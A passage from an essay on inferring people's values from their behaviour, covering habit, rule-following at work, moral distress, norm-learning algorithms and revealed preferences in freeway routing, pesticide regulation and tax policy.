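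They start from a model in which two systems control behaviour. The planning system predicts the consequences of each option from what the person knows about the situation. The habit system stores the average reward that each action has brought in the past and favours actions with a high average. It takes little effort, but it is slow to adapt. Suppose that a woman has rated 50 boxes of cinema popcorn at 5 out of 7, and the next box is stale and rates only 2.7. Her stored average becomes

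(50 × 5 + 2.7) / 51 = 4.95

which is hardly any change, whereas the planning system would have her put the box down. A shortcut that has just opened has no stored average at all, however much time it would save.

In one experiment, 264 online participants saw a figure on a map take the shortest route home either two or eight times. A shortcut then opened, and 94% of those who had seen two trips predicted that the figure would take it, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight. These predictions probably gave habit too little weight. Gershman and colleagues cite research on virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half of the new shortcuts.

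Even the fall from 94% to 86% need not mean that participants were thinking of habit. Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees a person take the same route eight times may become surer that the person prefers it. In a follow-up, they told participants that a commuter called Bob might have formed a habit. Participants thought Bob was more likely to miss the shortcut the more days he had been commuting, up to a probability of about 50%. When the instructions did not mention habit, the number of days made no significant difference.

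Participants gave more weight to habit in a story about a door. A new employee hears that his office doorknob jams if he turns it anticlockwise. He does so anyway, and a colleague is stuck inside all day. Participants rated his blame at 69 on a scale from 0 to 100 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise, but at 48 if they turned anticlockwise, which meant he could have acted from habit. In another version, they blamed him less if he was preoccupied with a meeting than if he had nothing else on his mind.

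Blaming someone less is not quite the same as drawing a weaker conclusion about what he wants. The experiments came closest to testing the latter when 41 people were asked why the employee had turned the knob the wrong way. When habit could explain the mistake, 32 chose habit and one thought he had wanted to trap his colleague. When habit could not explain it, five thought he had wanted to trap him. This suggests that observers treat habitual acts as weaker evidence of preference, but the numbers are too small to settle the question.

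Computer models often make no such allowance. As *Towards fluid human-agent collaboration* explains, one standard approach to inferring mental states begins by assuming that people act rationally. A simple way to relax the assumption is to suppose that a person acts from habit with probability h and plans the rest of the time. If she would pick her usual route with probability p when planning, she takes it with probability

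h + (1 − h) × p

If she follows habit on half of days (h = 0.5) and would choose the usual route on only 10% of days when she plans (p = 0.1), she takes it on 55% of days overall. An observer who assumes that she always plans will conclude that she slightly prefers it. To estimate h, the observer also needs to see how she responds to a change, such as a strike, a new shortcut or a decline in the quality of her usual route.

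### Habit as stored value

Gershman and colleagues point out, however, that people form habits because an action has been rewarding, and that with enough experience in a stable environment, habits lead towards the most rewarding behaviour and save the effort of planning. If habits store the results of past evaluation in this way, an analyst would be wrong to dismiss them as mere inertia.

The strike gives this defence some support, because the great majority of commuters who had to travel differently went back to their old route once they could. Inertia may have drawn some of them back, and others may have tried only a bad alternative on crowded, delayed trains, but for many the old route probably was better. The defence fails for the people who switched. A habit can store only the results of what a person has tried, and they had not tried the route they turned out to prefer. Stored value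 can also go out of date, as it did for the popcorn eaters. And what rewards a person in the moment may not be what she cares about on reflection, as is the case for many smokers.

Virtue ethics, a tradition that goes back to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, holds that people become kind or honest by practising, and that the habits they acquire are part of their character. A woman who gives up her seat to an elderly passenger without deliberating may be kinder than one who has to talk herself into it. If so, an analyst who counted only deliberate acts would miss the best evidence of her values.

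But Aristotle did not think repetition was enough, since a virtuous person also has to choose the act for its own sake. The psychologists' tests can help distinguish virtue from a response to a cue. If the woman gives up her seat only on her usual train and never in a waiting room, or keeps insisting after the passenger explains that it hurts him to sit, the setting is probably controlling her behaviour. If she is just as considerate in unfamiliar places and stops when her help is no use, her habit expresses concern for others. A record of her usual train journeys would look the same in both cases.

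Fiery Cushman, one of Gershman's co-authors, argued in 2020 that people can learn from rationalising their habits. Experience shapes habits, so someone who asks what would make hers sensible may recover information she didn't know she had. A commuter who wonders why she always changes trains at the same station might realise that the connection there is more reliable. How well this works depends on what shaped the habit. If she chose the route because of a misleading map, she may invent a false reason for it. She may also come to care about the reason she invented, much as patients may come to endorse an answer that somebody else marked on their advance directive. Her explanation is then evidence of what she values now, but not of why she first took the route.

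### What Google Maps learns from drivers

Navigation companies infer preferences from far more journeys than any transport researcher does. In *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, Barnes (2023) and his team at Google applied inverse reinforcement learning to the routes people take. He writes that real travel patterns are often "the most natural visibility we have into travelers' preferences".

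*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the system, which gives every stretch of road a score based on features such as predicted travel time, distance, surface and speed limit, and picks the route with the best total. Training adjusts the scores until these routes resemble the ones people took. The largest version has 360 million adjustable numbers, including a separate correction for each stretch of road. The researchers trained it on 110 million trips and tested it on another 10 million from the same two weeks.

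The researchers measured how often the system's route exactly matched the one the person had taken. For driving worldwide, the share rose from 42.8% under an older method, which combined travel time with hand-set penalties for things like U-turns, to 49.6%. They report this as a 15.9% improvement relative to the older method's score. For scooters and other two-wheelers, which they tested in a smaller area, the share rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. Both figures measure how well the system predicted people's routes, and nobody asked the drivers whether they would have preferred another route.

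Some of what the system learned was not a preference. In Nottingham, Google's map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, though the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the system learned to give the gated stretch a large bonus. The bonus usefully corrects the map, but it isn't evidence that drivers prefer gated roads.

All the trips came from people who had the app's navigation switched on, so the data almost certainly includes routes the app suggested. The researchers removed trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths, but they describe no correction for the app's influence. They accept that the system will learn some scores that don't reflect what users prefer.

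Drivers don't always take the routes Google Maps suggests. The researchers rejected a simpler design that would only have ranked the app's five or so suggestions, because the driver's actual route was often not among them. Changes in traffic or a brief detour could also have caused some of these mismatches, so we can't tell from them how often drivers deliberately ignore the app.

Suppose drivers like two routes equally, but 80% take whichever one the app suggests. The log-odds of taking the suggested route are about 1.4, entirely because of the suggestion. A system that trains on these trips without accounting for this effect will infer that drivers prefer the suggested route and keep suggesting it. It will also score well, since drivers will take its route on 80% of trips.

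Using only trips without navigation would remove the app's influence, but not the effects of habit or of never having tried the alternatives. Google could learn more by randomly varying which of two similar routes the app suggests. Drivers who took the same route whatever the app suggested would be consistent choosers, and their trips would be much better evidence of what they prefer. Larcom and colleagues propose using journey planners to nudge travellers into experimenting more. Random suggestions would also do this, and could help some drivers discover a better route without waiting for a strike.

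## Rule-following at work

Much of what people do at work follows a procedure that somebody else wrote. Two nurses who check every dose together may care about their patients, worry about losing their jobs, or do what the ward has always done, and the drug chart looks the same in each case. Researchers have tested how far people comply with rules that serve no purpose, where the rule itself is the only reason to comply.

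### Waiting at a red light on a screen

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) gave each online participant a dollar that shrank by five cents a second until the participant had moved a circle to a finishing line. A red traffic light in the way turned green after 12 seconds, but participants could click through it at any time. They read in the instructions that the fastest would earn the most and that the rule was to wait for green. Waiting cost them 50 to 60 cents.

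Participants were anonymous and alone, and jumping the light carried no punishment and hurt no one, yet 70% waited. When participants first had to answer questions about how much waiting would cost them, the share fell to 58%, which suggests that some of the 70% had not been thinking about the money. The habit of stopping at real traffic lights explains little of this, because 60% still waited in an abstract version with a grey area and a cross in place of the light.

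Kimbrough and Vostroknutov designed the original version of the task, in which a stick figure walks past five red lights. In their 2015 paper, *Norms Make Preferences Social*, waiting at every light cost €2 out of a possible €6. Of the 552 participants who read that the rule was to wait, 62.5% waited at all five lights. Another 48 read only that each light would turn green after five seconds, and 12.5% of them waited at all five.

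### What an observer would conclude

Someone who saw only the first group's records and didn't know about the rule would conclude that most people will pay €2 to stand at red lights. In the noisy-choice model, 62.5% corresponds to log-odds of about 0.5 in favour of waiting. Based on the second group, the log-odds without a rule are about −1.9, so the rule raised them by about 2.5. That estimate is rough, because the second group was small and a few people in it may have taken the lights themselves as an instruction.

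Gächter and colleagues' participants gave up 48% of their possible earnings on average by waiting at a pretend traffic light. In dictator games, where one person decides how to share money with a stranger, people give up about 28%. If both figures measured what people care about, people would care more about waiting at the light than about a stranger's welfare, which seems strange.

A further experiment by Gächter and colleagues shows how a rule can distort an estimate of moral weight. They provisionally donated a dollar to the Red Cross for each participant, and cancelled the donation if the participant went through the red light. About 61% waited, compared with 55% in a parallel group with no donation at stake. Without that comparison, the 61% figure would suggest that most participants valued a dollar for the Red Cross at more than the 50 to 60 cents that waiting cost them.

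The donation therefore raised compliance by only about 7 percentage points, barely more than the margin of error, and some of the people it persuaded might not have complied without the rule. The share who would have given up the money for the donation alone could be anything from zero to 61%. The choices of the 39% who jumped the light are more informative, because they kept 50 to 60 cents even though doing so cost the Red Cross a dollar.

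### Why people complied

Gächter and colleagues distinguish four motives for following a rule: respect for the rule itself, incentives such as punishment, expectations about what other people do and approve of, and concern for anyone the rule protects. Only respect and expectations apply in the basic task. To separate these two, they asked people to decide in advance whether they would wait at the light if various shares of other participants followed the rule, or disapproved of breaking it. About 23% would wait regardless, and roughly 30% would wait only if enough others followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it. Most of the rest would never wait or gave answers with no clear pattern.

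Gächter and colleagues treat the 23% as a measure of intrinsic respect for rules. They arrive at it by ruling out other motives, so it could include people who only wanted to please the experimenters. They accept this but reply that a rule is itself a demand, so a wish to meet the experimenter's demand is part of what they set out to study.

People who follow a rule only when others do are easily mistaken for people who believe in it. When participants watched six others jump the light, 55% still waited, compared with 77% of those who saw nobody else. A workplace where everyone obeys a rule may therefore employ many people who would drop it if their colleagues did. With the donation at stake, a 10% risk of losing all their earnings as punishment made almost no difference to compliance, but a 90% risk raised it from 62% to 78%. These results may not apply to employees, who can lose their jobs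 for breaking a rule, because the participants were mostly American online workers deciding about a dollar.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov tested whether rule-followers are simply kinder people, using a game in which groups of four could keep their money or pay it into a common fund that benefited everyone. When the researchers grouped people by how long they had waited at the traffic lights, the rule-following groups were still paying in 64% of their money in the tenth round, compared with 29% for the rule-breaking groups. But in randomly mixed groups, waiting time did not predict how much a person paid in. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov conclude that waiting time measures how much people mind breaking norms, and that rule-followers cooperate as long as others do. If they are right, some generosity in experiments is rule-following. A person who gives a stranger half the money may care about the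 stranger or may feel that one ought to share.

### Routines and roles

At work, people usually learn a rule as one part of a larger routine. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, whose 1982 book made routines central to the study of firms, described a routine as both a store of an organisation's knowledge and a truce between members with conflicting interests. The terms of a truce depend on who had power when it was made, so a procedure can reflect a priority that none of the parties would have chosen.

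Some researchers dispute that routines are a source of inertia. In *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change*, Feldman and Pentland distinguish the general pattern of a routine from the specific actions particular people take to carry it out. Those actions vary, and the variations can change the routine. *Applying organizational routines in understanding organizational change* (2005) adds that carrying out a routine often takes effort, unlike an automatic habit.

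An organisation's files may not show what its workers care about. Suppose two charity caseworkers follow the same intake procedure. When an applicant misses an appointment, one closes the file, as the procedure allows, while the other first rings the applicant twice during her lunch break. The database marks both cases as handled correctly, but nobody recorded the phone calls, which show what the second caseworker cares about. Researchers who study routines often watch people at work, which is one way to notice such differences.

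The political scientists James March and Johan Olsen questioned whether people at work consult their preferences at all. In *The logic of appropriateness*, they describe people as following rules because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate, and as trying to meet the obligations of their role. A 2007 post on the blog Organizations and Markets, also titled *The Logic of Appropriateness*, contrasts this with rational choice, in which a person starts from her alternatives and preferences. Under the logic of appropriateness, she starts by asking what kind of situation she is in, who she is, and what someone like her should do in it.

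If the caseworker gives current clients priority because that is what caseworkers do, her decisions reflect how she understands the role. She might set different priorities as a volunteer or a trustee of the same charity. Comparing her decisions in two roles would help to show which priorities are her own, although she may believe, on reflection, that different roles carry different duties.

### Moral distress

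Some people follow a rule they believe is wrong. The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in the 1980s for knowing the right thing to do when the institution makes it nearly impossible. Tutty, West and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Distress and Occupational Burnout in US Physicians*, give the example of a doctor who feels forced to continue life support that cannot help the patient.

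In a US survey, 5,741 practising doctors rated the moral distress their work had caused them in the previous two weeks, from 0 to 10. Of these doctors, 39.1% gave a score of 4 or more, which counts as high. Among people of working age, 41.6% of doctors had high scores, compared with 14.2% of workers in other fields. Only about 8% of the doctors who received the survey took part, and distressed doctors may have been keener than others to answer, or too busy to do so.

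Reported rates among nurses are often higher but vary widely. *Moral distress and associated factors among nurses working in public hospitals* found high distress in 73.1% of 349 Ethiopian nurses, and cites rates from 24.3% in Iran to 83.7% in northern Ethiopia. Some of this variation comes from how distress is measured. *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons* describes a standard questionnaire in which staff rate 27 situations from 0 to 4, once for how often they happen and once for how much distress they cause. Multiplying the two ratings for each situation and adding up the results gives a total between 0 and 432, but researchers have not agreed on what total counts as high. This makes the published rates a poor basis for ranking countries, though they suggest that many clinicians regularly act against their own judgement.

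Inferring clinicians' values from their conduct can get their preferences backwards. A doctor who continues futile life support under protest makes the same entry in the notes as one who believes in it. A hospital could learn which recorded acts its staff think are wrong by asking them about each situation separately.

The doctor is free to refuse, but her compliance shows only that she would rather continue than face the consequences of refusing, just as someone may keep a default because it is hard to change. If refusing could lead to a lawsuit or end her career, she may comply and still care a great deal about sparing the patient, as the intensive care doctors in Istanbul may have done.

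Moral distress may also change who creates the records. Among doctors with high distress, 34% intended to leave their current practice within two years, compared with 18% of the others. If they leave and less troubled colleagues replace them, the hospital's records will look the same but come from people who object less.

Distress scores are also limited evidence of values. A rule can distress a doctor even if she would defend it on reflection, such as one that lets families refuse a treatment she recommends. A low score does not show that a worker agrees with the rules, either. More than half of the workers in other fields scored zero, and some of them may never have had to choose between a procedure and their conscience.

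### When compliance expresses a value

People can also follow rules for reasons they would endorse. In the University of Amsterdam article *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Molleman says people act partly from "a sincere belief in the legitimacy of rules". His experiments with Gächter and Nosenzo are consistent with this, but they measured compliance and expectations, not whether participants thought the experimenter had a right to set the rule.

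Hoeft et al. (2025) describe the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of respect for authority. Without a legal norm, he thought, people may weigh all the reasons for and against an act, much as economists imagine. A norm simplifies the decision by giving those who accept it a reason to stop weighing. A caseworker who follows her charity's rule out of respect for authority is acting on a value. But her decisions reveal nothing about how she would weigh an applicant's time against a client's, because she has left that question to the people who made the rule.

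Fairness to colleagues is another reason to follow the rule. If the caseworker makes exceptions for applicants she finds sympathetic, her colleagues' applicants wait longer. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that societies use inflexible rules to deal with uncertainty about whether someone is failing to cooperate. People often have good reasons for not doing their part, but others may struggle to tell these from convenient excuses. A rule without exceptions avoids disputes over which reasons are valid, though judging each case separately would sometimes produce a better result.

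Employees may also trust that a procedure contains knowledge they lack. A new nurse who doesn't know why two people must check a dose can reasonably assume that the rule exists because somebody once made a serious mistake. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) similarly describes rules as stored results of the agreements people would reach if they had time to bargain over each case. Like habits, stored agreements can go out of date. A sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles may no longer have a purpose once the emergency is over.

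### Observations that would separate respect from routine

What people do after a rule lapses can help show why they followed it. Someone who complied out of respect for authority has no reason to continue, while someone acting from habit may carry on without noticing the change. A person who believes in the rule's purpose may also carry on, but should stop in cases where following the rule doesn't serve that purpose. If nurses keep checking doses in pairs after the requirement ends, and do so mainly for dangerous drugs, they probably care about preventing errors. Routine is the more likely explanation if they check vitamin tablets just as carefully.

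The group without a rule in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's experiment comes closest to such a test, but its members had never been given the rule. In a better version, experimenters would tell participants after several rounds that the rule no longer applied and count how many kept waiting.

How employees respond when a rule changes provides different evidence of why they followed the old one. An employee who respects the authority behind the rule should switch promptly and try to follow the new one properly. One who slips back into the old procedure when tired is showing signs of habit. One who valued what the old rule achieved may comply with the new rule but argue against it, or find another way to achieve the same thing.

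Conflicts between a rule and a duty probably reveal the most about a person's values. Suppose a patient needs a drug at once and the second nurse, who must check it, is ten minutes away. A nurse who sees the double check as a way to protect patients will probably give the drug alone and report that she did. One who waits may be following routine, but she may also fear dismissal, or believe that exceptions made under pressure cause more deaths than they prevent. To find out which, an observer would need to ask for her reasons and know what penalty she expected. The evidence would be clearer in hospitals that promise not to punish reported exceptions.

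### Algorithms that infer norms separately from desires

A value learner that explained all behaviour by desires would conclude that distressed doctors want to give futile treatment. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built simulated agents that avoid this mistake by assuming that others pursue their own desires while complying with a shared set of norms. When another agent appears to act against its own interest, they treat this as evidence of a norm.

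The agents live in a small world where they eat apples, which grow back more slowly if the river becomes polluted. In one experiment, three experienced agents followed five norms, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory and, for agents in the role of cleaner, cleaning the river when it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer watched them and considered 68 possible norms, starting with a low belief in each. After every action it updated its belief by Bayes' rule:

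new odds that the norm exists = old odds × (probability of the action if the norm exists / probability of the action if it does not)

Suppose the newcomer thinks there is a 5% chance that a norm forbids taking apples from another's territory. It then sees a hungry agent walk past such an apple, which it would expect 90% of the time if the norm existed and 10% of the time otherwise. This multiplies the odds by nine and raises the newcomer's belief to 32%. A second such observation raises it to 81% and a third to about 97%.

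The newcomer learned most of the five norms within 300 steps, while methods that learn by trial and error without a model of the world have needed millions. On average it found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it came to believe in were real. Some of the false norms were close to real ones but had a slightly different threshold. Others arose from accidents of the environment. For example, the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved about while it was more than 55% polluted, and the newcomer concluded that doing so was forbidden.

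The newcomer made the opposite mistake about a duty that was hard to fulfil. Farmers were supposed to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do it and often failed. After 300 steps, the newcomer gave this norm a probability of only about 40%. An algorithm that learned from an understaffed hospital might similarly decide that nurses have no duty to sit with dying patients, because the nurses rarely have time to do it.

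The method can recognise a sacrifice only if it starts with accurate assumptions about what people want. In the simulation, agents like apples and dislike effort. A newcomer who did not know this could not tell whether an agent walked past an apple because of a strong norm or a weak desire for apples. The method also does not show whether anyone endorses the norms it finds. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put together three agents who initially had little belief in any norm. Each tried out possible norms and took the others' compliance as evidence, until they all agreed on a set of rules. Many of these rules had no function, and an observer would have seen the agents faithfully follow priorities that none of them had started with.

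### Rules with no direct value

Human societies have rules that *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls "silly" because following them brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, however much the rules mean to the people who follow them. The paper gives the example of the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. The men use only dark feathers and keep their arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine.

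An algorithm that assumed the men only wanted to hunt would count most of this work as wasted effort. The other villagers mock the one man who makes long arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialise with them. The mockery is good evidence that the practice is a norm, since people seldom mock someone for not sharing their private habits.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules can be collectively useful, because each one gives people another chance to see whether their neighbours still enforce rules. They simulated groups of 100 members who benefited from staying only if enough of the others punished violations of important rules. When members lost confidence in enforcement without good cause, groups with many silly rules were more likely to survive. When enforcement really had declined and members were better off leaving, these groups broke up sooner. Both results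 held only if the silly rules took little effort to follow, and where members were already confident about enforcement, the extra rules were just a burden.

According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a value learner that ignores the difference between silly and important rules will make two errors. It will predict that dress codes are as similar from place to place as rules against dangerous driving, although arbitrary rules can vary for no reason. It will also treat every rule it sees people enforce as equally important. This does little harm while it can obey them all, but in an emergency it would compromise on safety as readily as on uniforms.

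Current language models have trouble working out unstated rules. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed them in simulated communities with hidden, arbitrary norms, such as queueing in a zigzag. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of trials. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44%, rising to 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of the difficulty lay in working the norm out. The models revised their beliefs mainly after being penalised themselves, less after seeing others penalised, and hardly at all after seeing others comply. In one trial, GPT-5.6 Sol kept believing in a nonexistent rule while other agents broke it 173 times without penalty. This weakness would matter for learning from workplace records, which mostly show people complying with rules and rarely show what happens when someone breaks them.

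## Government decisions read as moral weights

Government agencies leave records of their decisions. When an agency routes a road through a neighbourhood or bans a pesticide, it trades money against homes or health, so economists have inferred moral weights from such decisions, much as they do from a person's choices. But an agency's officials may disagree with one another, and they work under laws and precedents that other people set.

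### Freeway routes in California

In the mid-1960s a graduate student at Berkeley was analysing where California's highway agency had put its freeways. According to the economics website Econlib, the student asked the economist Daniel McFadden for help. His solution extends the noisy-choice formula to more than two options. If V is the value of a route to the agency, the probability that it picks route 1 is

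P(1) = e^(V1) / (e^(V1) + e^(V2) + e^(V3) + ...)

The analyst writes V as a weighted sum of each route's features, then finds the weights that make the agency's actual choices most probable. In an invented example, every extra million dollars of cost lowers V by 0.2 and every demolished home lowers it by 0.02. The agency then acts as if sparing a home were worth $100,000.

McFadden (1975) set out the method in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, and a second article with the same title, McFadden (1976), presented the evidence from the California Division of Highways. He tested what kind of cost-benefit calculation the agency used, how it valued indirect costs and benefits, and whether political factors influenced its choice of routes.

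McFadden inferred a rule and said the agency behaved "as if" it were following it, which leaves open whether staff were applying a procedure. Engineers who cared about people's homes would choose the same routes as engineers who filled in a worksheet with a $100,000 penalty for each demolition. But in the second case, the penalty reflects the judgment of whoever wrote the worksheet, who may only have been estimating the cost of compensation. An analyst could tell the two cases apart by checking whether the agency's choices changed when the worksheet did.

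Politics can also affect the weights. Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023), in *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, compared the plans for California's high-speed railway, which voters approved in 2008, with alternative designs. Support for the railway was higher in places that stood to gain more from it, and the comparison suggests that the planners cared a great deal about winning votes. An analyst who ignored the planners' interest in votes might conclude that they gave residents of some places more moral weight than residents of others.

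### The price of a cancer case

Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992), in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided whether to ban cancer-causing pesticides on food crops. Between 1975 and 1989 the agency completed reviews of 19 such pesticides. It decided separately for each crop, making 245 decisions, 96 of them bans. Cropper and colleagues analysed 242 of the decisions with a probit model, which is closely related to the noisy-choice formula. They estimated how the probability of a ban depended on the cancer risk to people who apply the pesticide, people who mix it and people who eat the food, and on how much growers would lose in the first year after a ban.

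Higher risks to applicators made a ban more likely, and larger losses to growers made it less likely. Comparing the two effects gives an implied price for each case of cancer. The table shows the calculation for an extra lifetime risk of one in a million to every person in a group, in 1986 dollars:

| | Applicators | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed (assumed) | 10,000 | 210 million |
| Years of exposure (assumed) | 35 | 70 |
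| Extra cancer cases per year | 0.00029 | 3 |
| Growers' losses that would offset the risk | $10,000 | $182,000 |
| Implied value of avoiding one case | $35 million | $60,000 |

The EPA therefore acted as if a case of cancer in an applicator mattered nearly 600 times as much as one in a consumer. Both figures are imprecise. The margin of error around the $35 million is about zero to more than $70 million, and dietary risk had a statistically significant effect in only one of the three main versions of the model. The decisions were also not fully independent, since 44 of the 96 bans concerned a single pesticide, captan.

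### Moral priorities, legal categories or lobbying

Cropper and colleagues suggest that the EPA may have cared more about applicators because each faced a much larger risk. The median lifetime risk was 1 in 100,000 for an applicator and 2.3 in 100 million for a consumer. Applicators are also easier to identify, and people will often spend more to save identifiable victims than statistical ones. On reflection, someone could defend the first priority, which favours people at higher risk. But officials may also have distrusted the dietary estimates, which usually assumed that farmers used the pesticide on every acre and left the maximum legal residue. In that case, part of the gap reflects a belief about the evidence rather than a difference in moral weight.

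Another explanation is that EPA officials may have looked at the risk to a typical applicator or consumer. The agency's documents seldom stated how many applicators a pesticide affected, so officials could hardly have weighed the number of cancer cases among them. If they had treated equal individual risks in the two groups as equally serious, preventing an applicator's case would have appeared about 10,500 times as valuable as preventing a consumer's, because there were so few applicators. The actual gap was much smaller because a given individual risk counted about 18 times as much when it fell on consumers. The EPA therefore put applicators first if one counts cases, but consumers first if one compares individual risks.

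The options available to an agency also affect what can be inferred from its decisions. In about half of its decisions, the EPA allowed a pesticide with restrictions, such as requiring applicators to wear protective clothing. Cropper and colleagues had to count these as decisions not to ban, although some of the restrictions protected applicators. Workers who harvest the crops don't appear in the risk figures, because the EPA protected them by regulating the time between spraying and harvest. An analyst who looked only at the bans might wrongly conclude that the agency gave these workers no weight.

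The EPA considered growers' losses because Congress had told it to balance the risks of pesticides against their benefits. *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* (1996) says only two American environmental statutes require this balancing. Differences in the implied value of a life between, say, pesticide and air pollution rules could therefore come from the statutes, but they need not, since a summary of that research in the magazine *Resources* reports that the EPA acted as if both costs and lives saved influenced its standards. Differences between statutes are a poor explanation for the gap between applicators and consumers, because the same statute covers both.

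Lobbying clearly affected which pesticides the EPA banned. Environmental groups commented on 49% of the proposed decisions, and their comments made a ban more likely, while comments from growers and academics made one less likely. But adding the comments to the model hardly changed the implied value of avoiding a case among applicators, which stayed between $32 million and $39 million. Lobbying therefore doesn't seem to explain that figure, although Cropper and colleagues could not measure the influence of pesticide manufacturers, who commented on almost every decision, or of private meetings before the EPA made its proposals.

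### The weights that would justify a tax system

Tax systems seem to reveal a government's priorities more directly, because they set out how much it takes from people at each income. Economists who use the inverse-optimum method assume that a government has chosen the best tax system by its own standards, then work out how much it must value an extra dollar for people at each income.

Let g be the value of an extra dollar to a top earner, on a scale where a dollar spread evenly over the population is worth 1. Suppose the government considers raising the top tax rate, t, just enough to take one more dollar from top earners if they don't change their behaviour. It gains a dollar and top earners lose something worth g. But some of them will work less or report less income, which costs the government a × ε × t / (1 − t) dollars in revenue. Here ε is the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage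 by which reported income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra dollar. The number a describes the distribution of top incomes, and is lower when they are more concentrated. If the existing rate is the best one, the gain and the losses must cancel out, so

g = 1 − a × ε × t / (1 − t)

If the tax rate is 42.5%, the elasticity is 0.25 and *a* is 1.5, the lost revenue is 28 cents and *g* is 0.72. A government that thinks this rate is ideal must value a dollar for a top earner at 72% of a dollar shared among everyone.

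This result depends on what the government believes about taxpayers. If it thinks the elasticity is 0.9, the same tax rate implies a g of almost exactly zero. The government may then place no value on an extra dollar for the rich and still keep the rate at 42.5%, because it expects a higher rate to raise no more money.

### Dutch parties and the existing tax system

Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, applied a fuller version of the method to election programmes. Before each Dutch election, the main parties voluntarily submit detailed tax and benefit plans to a government research institute, the CPB, which calculates their effects. Jacobs and colleagues used the 2002 plans of four parties: the Socialist Party, the Labour Party, the Christian Democrats and the conservative-liberal VVD. They also used the CPB's estimates of how people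 respond to taxes, so they had much the same information as the parties.

As expected, the left-wing parties gave somewhat more weight to the poor and less to the rich than the right-wing parties. But all four gave middle earners more weight than the working poor. The weights also fell slightly below zero at the top, which would mean the parties wanted to make top earners poorer even at a cost to everyone else. The negative weights disappear if top earners respond less to taxes than the CPB assumed, but the high weight on the middle remains under every elasticity Jacobs and colleagues tried.

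Some of the weights are unlikely to reflect anyone's values. The Socialist Party planned to withdraw a child subsidy completely at an income of €90,000. Taken literally, this implies that the party cared much more about families just below that income than about families just above it. More likely, the party wanted to limit the subsidy and had to stop it somewhere. The Christian Democrats proposed more support for low-income families, but this did not raise their weight on the poor, because the weights depend on how fast support falls as income rises as well as on how generous it is.

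The parties' weights were also close to those implied by the existing tax system. On a measure based on the variance of the weights, Labour and the VVD departed from that system by 2 to 3%, the Christian Democrats by 5% and the Socialists by 14%. Jacobs and colleagues call this a strong status quo bias and contrast it with the parties' heated rhetoric. They suggest that parties compete for the many middle-income voters, avoid proposals that would make coalitions harder to form, and face resistance from groups that benefit from current arrangements. They call their results "political weights" because the weights reflect strategy as well as views about redistribution.

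When a party starts from the existing system, its plan can imply values very different from its own. Suppose the existing weight on poor households is 1 and a party thinks it should be 1.5, but proposes only a tenth of the change it wants because its coalition partners would reject more. The method then gives the party a weight of 1.05. The direction of the change is better evidence of the party's values than the inferred weight, much as an objection to being an organ donor is more informative than silence. The Socialists' proposal to raise benefits for people without jobs suggests that they wanted to do more for them, but it doesn't show how much more.

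### High earners in the United States

The weights inferred from American tax policy are odd in a different way. Economists commonly assume that an extra dollar is worth less the richer a person is, so that someone with $60,000 has a third of the weight of someone with $20,000, and the top 1% have almost none. Lockwood and Weinzierl (2016), in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, inferred weights for 1979 to 2010. With an elasticity of 0.3, they found that the top 1% had a weight of more than 0.6 in 1990, 2000 and 2010, and that weights were nearly equal across the bottom 80% of earners.

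They describe the problem as a choice between three assumptions, of which at most two can be true:

- The inferred weights reflect what the public values.
- People's beliefs about how taxpayers respond are close to economists' estimates.
- The public gives very little weight to an extra dollar for the rich.

Beliefs about taxpayers are an unlikely explanation, because people would have to think that the elasticity was between about 1.0 and 1.4, whereas a major review put the best estimates between 0.12 and 0.40. Surveys don't clearly show that tax policy departs from public opinion. A substantial majority of Americans told Gallup between 1992 and 2014 that upper-income people paid too little, but when Lockwood and Weinzierl put the same question to 200 people online, far fewer gave that answer if they had first seen how much federal income tax each income group paid. Lockwood and Weinzierl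 conclude that we can't tell from the evidence which assumption is wrong.

A 1986 reform cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28%, and the inferred weight on high earners also rose sharply between 1980 and 1990. Americans may have become more sympathetic to the rich, or the reform may have corrected a tax system that had never matched their views. Which explanation is right matters if economists use the weights to judge other policies. Based on the 2010 weights, Americans would have given up only 4.3% of economic growth since 1979 to have it shared in proportion to income. Based on the 1980 weights, the figure is about three times as large.

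### What an unchanged tax code shows

A tax code or rulebook is built up from past compromises. Each part stays in force until somebody changes it, so it works like a default for the politicians who inherit it. Dutch marginal tax rates barely changed between 2001 and 2011, although the country had six governments and five general elections. The inverse-optimum method treats the tax system in any of those years as if the government had newly chosen it.

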